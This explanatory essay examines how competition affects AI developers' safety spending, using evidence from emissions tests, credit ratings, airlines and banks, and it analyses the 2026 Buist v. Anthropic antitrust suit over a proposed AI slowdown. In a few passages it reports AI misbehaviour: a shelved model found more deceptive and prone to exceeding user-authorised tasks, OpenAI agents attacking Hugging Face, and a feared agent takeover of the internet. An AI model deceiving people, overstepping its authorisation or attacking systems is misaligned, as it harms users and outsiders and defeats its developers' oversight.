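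Direct evidence on safety spending, from a study of corporate misconduct, also favors competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced such pressure. This fits the argument that customers can punish a firm only if they can leave it. However, injury rates usually measure harm to a firm's own workers, who, unlike most outsiders, can quit or claim compensation.

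### When customers want a lenient test

Competition can make safety worse even when buyers know exactly what they are getting. New York requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them at a price set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers want their cars to pass, but the pollution from a car that should have failed harms everyone nearby.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and allowed for each car's model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars failed. Each additional nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, so about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

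Stations had a good reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a station could earn far more from repairs than from the test. A single car might need over $2,000 of service and repairs a year.

Higher pass rates alone do not prove cheating, since garages in busy areas might be better at repairs. The differences between groups are more convincing evidence of it.

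| Group | Change in pass rate per extra rival, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles | No increase |
| Established stations | 0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | 0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | 0.11 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | No clear effect |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, with easier rules | 0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later, with stricter rules | About zero |

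The last two rows show how the cheating probably worked. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has checked its own systems since. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators not ready, while newer cars were allowed only one. This small rule change made cheating harder, and the effect of competition almost disappeared. A safety test that developers or testers can't easily manipulate might likewise stay reliable under much stronger competition.

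New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones did. They could not attract customers with a lower price, and 40% of them closed within a year. New stations with no rival nearby were stricter than average. A new AI developer can instead win customers by cutting its price, but it may also have less reputation to lose than an established one.

The study also shows why a legal market can be a poor measure of competitive pressure. Bennett and his co-authors repeated their analysis with distances from 0.1 to 1 mile and found an effect at every distance, though it was weaker at longer ones. Stations responded to any rival close enough to take their customers, but a court would have to pick one boundary and treat every station as either inside or outside it.

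Some AI customers also want less safety. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a chatbot that never refuses, and so might an honest security researcher who is tired of refusals. The parallel is closer for outside testers. If a developer pays a tester and can hire a different one next year, the tester has the same reason as a garage to be lenient. Competition among testers could then weaken safety checks even if competition among developers did not.

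Credit rating agencies have this conflict of interest as well. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to estimate how likely the company is to repay them, and investors use the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

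*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than others. For example, its average share in real estate rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s, but in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition affects ratings, those from S&P and Moody's should have changed more in industries such as real estate.

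Credit ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. In one estimate, an increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share raised the ratings of about one firm in five by one step, such as from A− to A. Comparing each firm only with itself over time reduced the estimate to one in nine. The effect was stronger for firms with heavy debts, which gain the most from a good rating.

The ratings also became worse at predicting which firms would default. When Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P had rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it had rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high. Simple accounting ratios predicted defaults as well as before, so the firms had probably not become harder to assess.

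Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is Klein and Leffler's, in which a new rival reduces the future profits that make honesty worthwhile. Investors may also need ten years or more to learn whether a long-term bond rating was right, so a rating agency benefits from an inflated rating now and is penalized much later, if at all. Learning whether a test for rare AI disasters was right takes even longer, because careless and careful developers can both go years without a disaster.

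Competition seems to work better when the people who rely on a judgment pay for it and can soon check it. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, whom investors pay indirectly and whose forecasts cover short periods. They also cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the only established agency. Their own study covers corporate bonds, so it does not show that competition caused the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

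It is also hard to be sure that Fitch's growth caused the change. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries where borrowing was booming, but some other difference between industries could have affected both its growth and the ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question with this problem in mind in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). For government bonds, the effect seems to depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, gained share. Stronger regulation of the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

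### Profits as a reason for care

If competition reduces care by reducing profits, less profitable firms should have worse safety records. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of revenue) the year before. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits.

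Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The association was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it can't simply reflect some airlines having better managers than others.

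The result was clearest for smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest ones. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow when profits are low, or that regulators watch them more closely. Near misses and other incidents showed a similar pattern between 1981 and 1986. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with slightly more at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

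*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) measured airlines' profits rather than the competition they faced. The two can move separately, because profit also depends on how well an airline is run. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, which let airlines compete much more freely. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterward, and weak evidence that accident rates had improved compared with the earlier trend. Federal safety rules stayed in force throughout, and they may have stopped airlines from cutting the most important precautions when fares fell.

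Later research suggests that the link between profit and safety is not linear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were less likely the further an airline was from its profit goal, in either direction. Each 10% deviation was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. This may be because managers just short of a target are the most tempted to cut spending on safety. If so, an AI developer might be more likely to shorten its tests when a launch would decide whether it meets a revenue forecast than when it is losing billions of dollars as planned.

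Banks show what can happen when firms have less future profit to protect and someone else pays for their failures. The US government insures deposits, so depositors have little reason to move their money from a risky bank to a safe one. For most of the system's history, banks paid the same rate for this insurance whatever risks they took. The owners keep the gain if a gamble succeeds, while the insurer repays the depositors if the bank fails.

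The owners do lose the bank's charter value if it fails, which is the value of the profits it expects to earn by staying in business. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of earning a bank $40 million and a 50% chance of ruining it. If the charter is worth $60 million, the owners lose $10 million on average by gambling (0.5 × $40 million − 0.5 × $60 million). If competition has reduced the charter's value to $20 million, they gain $10 million on average. The example leaves out any of their own money the owners would lose.

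Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used falling charter values to explain why deposit insurance worked well for about fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The 1988 version of the paper covers 85 large US bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks took more risk and held less capital as their charter values fell, and attributed the fall to growing competition. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results.

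Charter value could restrain an AI developer in the same way, unless its managers expected a rival that launched sooner to take the company's future profits anyway. That fear may be stronger in AI than in banking, because most of an AI developer's value depends on profits it has yet to earn, while a bank with a valuable charter was usually protecting profits it was already earning.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

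AI developers have accounted for pressure from rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards required before OpenAI releases a model that could help cause severe harm. It also allows OpenAI to lower these requirements if another frontier developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

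The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This is sometimes true. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to carry out an attack, blocking the explanation in ChatGPT protects few people. The argument is weaker for dangers that each model poses separately, such as an agent escaping from a test, because another company's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents safer.

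The requirement to stay safer than the rival limits how far OpenAI could lower its safety standards. If two developers both followed it, neither could justify lower standards by pointing to the other, since each would have to remain the safer of the two. Both could still lower their standards toward those of a careless third developer. The clause applies to any frontier developer, even one that a court would leave out of OpenAI's market.

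Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets the company relax some safeguards if its rivals do. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. These policies are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safety decisions, but they are not evidence that either company has already lowered a safeguard for this reason.

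In a July 2026 statement, staff at AI labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They see decisions that outsiders can't, so their account deserves some weight. But people who sign such a statement are probably more worried than their colleagues, and a company can find it convenient to blame competitors for its own choices. The statement doesn't measure how much testing the pressure has prevented.

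### Two costly decisions in 2026

Developers sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons even when rivals are close behind. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

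OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If customers saw it as a replacement, the decision made them wait roughly two to six weeks longer. Artificial Analysis ranked the new model second overall, which suggests that a developer can miss a launch date and remain competitive, although OpenAI could not have been sure of that in September.

The case contradicts the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer can risk waiting. But customers would have noticed some of the faults. A company that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions, so even a developer with no concern for outsiders might have held the model back. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its managers may have feared another accident, a lawsuit or a loss of customers, and the decision alone can't show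 which mattered most.

Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of investment in protecting outsiders. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made on that test (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

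Removing the material before training mostly benefits people whom attackers might have targeted, few of whom are Moonshot's customers. It also suits an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off a filter that the developer adds later. Moonshot did this while competing with larger American companies and other Chinese developers, so strong competition does not always prevent a developer from protecting outsiders.

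But the commercial cost may have been small. A company that wants a model to write ordinary software or summarize documents would probably not notice the lower score, and the model still ranked near the top overall. The lower score mattered more to security companies that use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. At 81%, the new model is still far more capable of hacking than the old one, so the decision only reduced the increase in danger.

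Each decision involves one company at one time, and nobody knows what either company would have done with fewer rivals. Companies also have more reason to announce that they held back a model or removed a dangerous ability than that they shortened a test. A list of public decisions will therefore tend to make developers look more careful than they are.

### The missing figures on safety spending

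AI developers publish no figures for safety staff, compute or testing time that an economist could compare across companies and years. Even honest totals might not be comparable, because one developer might count an engineer who makes a coding agent more reliable as safety staff, while another counts only people who study catastrophic risks. Compute is hard to divide between safety and other work because the same training run can make a model both more useful and less likely to deceive.

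Testing time would be easier to compare. Each developer could record when it finished training a model, when outside testers first received it, how many hours they spent testing it and when it went on sale. Researchers could then check whether the testing period became shorter when a rival was about to launch. They would also have to measure what the testers did, because AI agents can now run in a day many tests that once took people weeks.

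The same records could help researchers measure the effects of an antitrust order. Suppose a court ended an exclusive deal that had kept rival chatbots off most phones. Researchers could compare testing times before and after the order at the developer that lost the deal, using developers that had never depended on phones as a comparison group. Gaynor and his colleagues used this method for hospitals, but they had 160 hospitals to compare, and Bennett and his colleagues had more than 11,000 garages. With only a handful of frontier developers, a new manager or a serious accident at one of them could affect the average more than the court's order.

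## Agreements between rival AI developers to slow down or share safety work

A developer that expects to lose customers by testing its models for longer could ask its rivals to do the same. If they all did, none would fall behind the others. But their customers would have to wait longer for better models, and US law treats agreements between competitors more strictly than almost anything a company does alone. In September 2026, leaders of four AI developers publicly discussed slowing down, and six days later four subscribers sued the companies.

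### Three tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement based on its type alone, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. If OpenAI and Google agreed to charge at least $30 a month for a chatbot, they could not defend the agreement by showing that they had a small market share or would spend the money on safety. The Supreme Court reserves this rule for practices that courts have enough experience with to expect that they will nearly always cause harm.

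Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually by defining a market and proving that the defendants have market power in it. The defendants can then show that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

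The quick look is a shortened review that falls between the two. A court uses it when an agreement is not a per se offense but anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that it is likely to harm customers. The court presumes harm and asks the defendants to justify the agreement. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that a lower court had used the quick look too readily against dentists' limits on advertising. Patients find it hard to judge dental care, so the limits might have protected them from misleading claims. AI developers could make a similar argument for limits on safety claims that customers can't check.

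Even the full rule of reason does not always require a court to define a precise market when the parties are competitors. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The FTC did not need a detailed market analysis because it had direct evidence of the refusal's effects. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Court confirmed the distinction between agreements among competitors and agreements between a company and its customers. An agreement with customers may be harmless unless the company has market power, so a court must define the market to judge it.

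No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, but the existing cases allow some predictions.

| Agreement between frontier developers | Likely test | Would the market definition matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the same safety fee to every subscription | Per se rule | No |
| Release no more than one frontier model a year each | Per se rule or quick look | Little, if at all |
| Release no model until it passes a joint test | Quick look or rule of reason | Possibly |
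| Publish results from the same safety test | Rule of reason | Yes |
| Pool money for research on detecting deception | Rule of reason | Yes |

Agreements to limit releases, in the second row, are the most disputed. Plaintiffs would call such a limit a plain restriction of output and quality. The developers would reply that courts have no experience of rivals slowing research to prevent a disaster, so they should examine the agreement's effects before condemning it.

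### Why the engineers lost

The leading case on safety as a defense concerns the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous structures.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the fear was justified. It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public. The Court pointed out that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also be dangerous, and said that exempting every such product would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

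An agreement to slow down has the same weakness as the engineers' code. Developers would defend it by telling a judge that competition makes them careless, but the better they proved this, the clearer it would be that their agreement worked by suppressing competition. They might add that a disaster could lead to a ban on AI and leave customers with no competition, but that argument could excuse a cartel in almost any dangerous industry.

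The decision leaves room for cooperation that helps customers choose or produces something the companies could not make alone. For example, developers could design a common test of whether a coding agent stays within its permissions and publish every model's score. Customers could then compare agents on this kind of safety, which they could not do before, and a developer with a good score could win business from its rivals. Pooled research that made every agent more reliable would also benefit customers directly.

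A lower risk of bioterrorism is harder to count as a competitive benefit, because most of the people it protects are not customers. Developers therefore have the weakest defense for restrictions that protect outsiders, even though competition gives them the least reason to provide that kind of safety. But they need a defense only if their agreement restricts competition, and sharing a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons probably would not.

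### When joint safety work goes wrong

Companies have also used safety standards to keep rivals out. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings, faced competition from plastic. The National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on a proposal to allow plastic conduit in its widely used electrical code. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as political lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust liability. A standards body dominated by the largest AI developers could similarly adopt a test that open-weight models were bound to fail.

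Antitrust authorities have twice accused carmakers of turning joint work on pollution into an agreement to do less about it. In 1969 the US Justice Department alleged that the large American manufacturers had conspired to delay equipment that cleaned exhaust fumes, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted other parts of the companies' cooperation, such as a common standard for the opening through which drivers add the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

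An agreement on AI safety could discourage developers from exceeding the agreed standard. If developers settled on eight weeks of testing as the industry standard, they might pressure a developer that wanted to advertise twelve not to do so, because it would make the others look bad. In that case, antitrust law would protect safety by protecting competition over it. The danger is smaller if the agreement sets only a minimum and leaves each developer free to do more.

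### The request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that progress had sharply accelerated since about the summer because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

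Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

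The first step is mostly outside Section 1, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement with a rival. The second step raises the legal problem, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of that step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would allow much less than permission to agree on release dates, but developers could hardly agree on limits to progress without discussing how fast each was moving.

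His rivals answered within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the subscribers' complaint quotes Elon Musk's reply that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step. Google DeepMind co-founder and chair Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

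Two days after the essay appeared, Altman went further, saying that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Fear of antitrust law had evidently not stopped the three companies from talking, although it may have limited what they said.

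### Buist v. Anthropic

The lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic* (No. 3:26-cv-10693), was filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They make a single claim under Section 1, that the four competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

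Price-fixing plaintiffs usually have to uncover a secret deal. In this case, the evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. This could discourage other companies from asking openly whether a safety project is legal, although an authority should want them to ask.

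The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement at all. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that inferred a conspiracy from the fact that telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. *Interstate Circuit* (1939) is more helpful to the subscribers. In that case, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to impose conditions on rival cinemas. The Court inferred an agreement among the distributors because each knew that the others had received the request, and almost all of them complied.

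The AI executives likewise knew who else had endorsed the proposal. But an endorsement such as "Dario is right" does not commit anyone to a release date. A cartel also needs a way to catch members that cheat, and the four companies had not agreed on a verifiable limit on their pace. The embedded evaluators could eventually make verification possible. Access that lets outsiders verify a safety promise could also let rivals enforce a slowdown, so a court might care a great deal about what evaluators are allowed to tell other companies.

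The plaintiffs allege that subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced, which Levine describes as a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose competition would raise the monthly value of a $20 subscription by $1 every month, and the agreement cut this gain to 80 cents. The subscriber would lose 20 cents in the first month, 40 cents in the second and $2.40 in the twelfth. The loss over a year would be $15.60, or $46.80 after tripling. For 50 million subscribers, that comes to $2.34 billion.

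The same subscriber would lose only $1.20 in the first three months, which illustrates a problem the plaintiffs concede. Developing a model takes months, so an agreement made in September had not yet affected any product on sale when they sued. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models, and that this is enough for a court order. Damages would be harder to justify, because a court would need to estimate how fast the models would have improved without the agreement, what competing developers would have charged for them, and how much subscribers gained if the extra time made the models more reliable.

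OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how difficult it would be to prove that an agreement caused a delay. The plaintiffs could point out that OpenAI shelved the model about two weeks after Altman called for slower progress, and cite the decision as an effect of the agreement. OpenAI could answer that the model had failed its own alignment tests and that a replacement came out in November. A delay that OpenAI chose for its own reasons is legal even if its rivals welcomed it.

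Under the per se rule or a quick look, the subscribers' theory in *Buist* does not depend on how the court defines the market. If the judge chooses the full rule of reason, the plaintiffs will have to either define a market or prove harm directly, and harm is hard to prove directly before any product has changed. The ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft in *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* did name a market.

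SpaceXAI would then have conflicting interests in how courts define the market. It wants a narrow chatbot market in its Texas case against OpenAI, but in California it would benefit from a broad one that includes open-weight models and other products from companies outside the alleged agreement.

OpenAI's response to the complaint was due on October 14, and the other three companies' responses were due a day later. The first case conference is on December 23. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs accept that developers may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. US law protects such lobbying even when competitors do it together and hope to limit competition.

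### How evidence of fierce competition helps both sides

Developers want to coordinate because competition is too intense for any of them to slow down alone. But evidence of that competition also shows a court how much competition an agreement would remove. In the hypothetical example below, one of several similar developers is deciding whether to test a finished model for another month.

| | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
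| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit lost by waiting alone | $20 million | $200 million |
| Profit lost if every developer waits | $10 million | $10 million |
| Saving from a lower risk of accidents | $50 million | $50 million |
| Does it wait without an agreement? | Yes | No |
| What an agreement changes | Nothing | Every developer waits, and each gains $40 million |

Developers facing weak competition don't need an agreement to test their models for longer, and customers lose nothing if they make one. If competition is fierce, an agreement lets developers test for longer, but customers wait an extra month for better models. If that month is worth $300 million to customers and the testing saves outsiders $1 billion, the net benefit to society is $700 million, not counting the developers' own gains. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* would count the loss to customers but ignore the benefit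 to outsiders.

A wider market definition does not remove the antitrust risk of an effective agreement to slow down. Under the rule of reason, four developers with 90% of frontier sales would face more legal risk than the same four with 45% of a market that included open-weight models. But if open-weight developers seriously constrain the four, they can also keep advancing while the four wait. A group of developers large enough to slow the frontier for long will usually also have market power.

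A market for US government contracts could be an exception, because it might exclude Chinese models. An agreement between American developers would probably harm government customers without doing much for safety.

### Doubts about an exemption

The Trump administration's first response was hostile. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that such companies want barriers to entry to protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would allow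 a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would be much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any slowdown that worked. Newcomers could overtake the companies that agreed to the limits unless a law extended the limits to everyone, and such a law would be a barrier to entry. An authority would therefore have to check details such as whether small developers faced the same costs as large ones and whether the limits ended on a fixed date.

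Anthropic's commercial position gave critics another reason for doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, but it also gives up the chance to extend its lead, so the effect on Anthropic would depend on the terms. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the plaintiffs in *Buist* quote those words against him.

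Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they offer a way for developers to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The EU's competition chief also sees competition as a protection against AI risk, so an exemption looks no more likely in Europe than in the United States.

Felstead, writing before the 2026 dispute, was more sympathetic to the companies. He argues that fear of antitrust liability can deter joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources even when they would clearly make AI safer, and he considers changes to legislation and agency policy that would create safe harbors. He also recognizes that companies could use cooperation to restrict output or divide markets. The case for a safe harbor is fairly strong for joint testing, which developers can do without limiting one another's releases, but much weaker for a slowdown, which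 is meant to limit them.

Antitrust specialists disagree mainly about whether companies need reassurance that they can legally cooperate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts from across the political spectrum whether such cooperation needed special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption from Congress, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought large developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance. Another conceded that legal uncertainty could discourage good projects but thought a standards body could handle safety within existing law. At least one thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, because otherwise companies might gradually stretch what the law allows.

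One expert argued that counting safety as a defense would be legally doubtful after *Professional Engineers* and would invite similar claims for other social goals. The survey is a useful collection of arguments, but without a published count of the answers, it can't show how common each view is among antitrust lawyers. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. Some evidence for this is that Anthropic and OpenAI, without any exemption, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results.

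### Letters, registered ventures and exemptions

The easiest way for a company to get reassurance about a planned project is to describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the project. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither can stop subscribers or rivals from suing, so a favorable letter would not have prevented *Buist*. It might still have helped the companies show that their project was reasonable.

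A letter from the agencies is useful only if it arrives in time. One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel asked for prompt replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies. During the pandemic in 2020, the two agencies promised to answer some public-health requests within seven days. Developers who found a dangerous fault in models already on sale would need a similarly fast reply.

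The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures stronger protection. Courts must judge a genuine venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the Justice Department and FTC pay only single damages instead of triple if they lose. Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that a court will find their joint project illegal and that it caused $1 billion of harm. Their expected cost is $150 million with triple damages and $50 million with single damages. If the research is worth $80 million to them, they will go ahead only if they qualify for single damages.

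Market definition matters under this statute because it tells courts to consider the effects on properly defined markets for research and for products. If the market is research on detecting deception in AI models, universities and nonprofit groups may provide plenty of competition, but the venture's members may look much more powerful if a court decides that it affects competition to build frontier models. Either way, the statute does not cover agreements that restrict members' other research, apart from limits they need to protect shared secrets, so developers could use it for joint safety research but not for an agreement to slow development.

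| Route | Who approves it | Main protection | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency | Shows the agency's view, but does not stop private suits | In theory, but approval looks unlikely |
| Registered research venture | Nobody, though members must notify both agencies | Rule of reason and single damages | No |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president's officials, with a finding by the attorney general | A defense against antitrust suits | Possibly, if officials linked it to national defense |
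| New statutory exemption | Congress | Whatever Congress grants | Yes |

Only the last two could reliably protect developers that agree to slow down. Both depend on politicians, and President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press. Congress does sometimes grant narrow exemptions, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats with one another. A comparable law for AI could let developers share reports of dangerous behavior and methods of attack, but not prices, customers or launch dates. It would probably improve incident response a lot but do very little to reduce the pressure to launch first.

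A general exemption is riskier because developers might use the extra time to cut costs or prepare their next products instead of working on safety. Congress could make the exemption depend on independent checks of what each company did during the delay, and have it expire after a year or two. These conditions would also address some of Ferguson's concerns, though they would not help a newcomer that the delay kept out of the market.

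### Slowing down without an agreement

Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), relied less on private coordination. It called for Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and to pace the frontier more generally. A law could slow every developer without any agreement between rivals. It would still reduce competition over speed, but Congress, unlike a judge applying the Sherman Act, is free to decide that the safety benefit is worth it.

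Amodei also described a way competition can improve safety without a law or an agreement. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. It works best for practices that staff value and can see, which may include some that protect people outside the company.

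Government encouragement is a weaker substitute for legislation. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord could make outside checks more common, but it does not call for a slowdown. The president's approval also would not protect a separate private agreement to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

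Any limit on the pace of AI also needs a way to measure that pace. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, although some of them advanced the frontier. A cap on training compute alone could therefore let progress continue. A cap on capabilities would work better, but developers would have to reveal how good their unreleased models were. Telling one another would mean sharing some of their most sensitive competitive information, so reporting only to a regulator or an independent evaluator would carry less antitrust risk.

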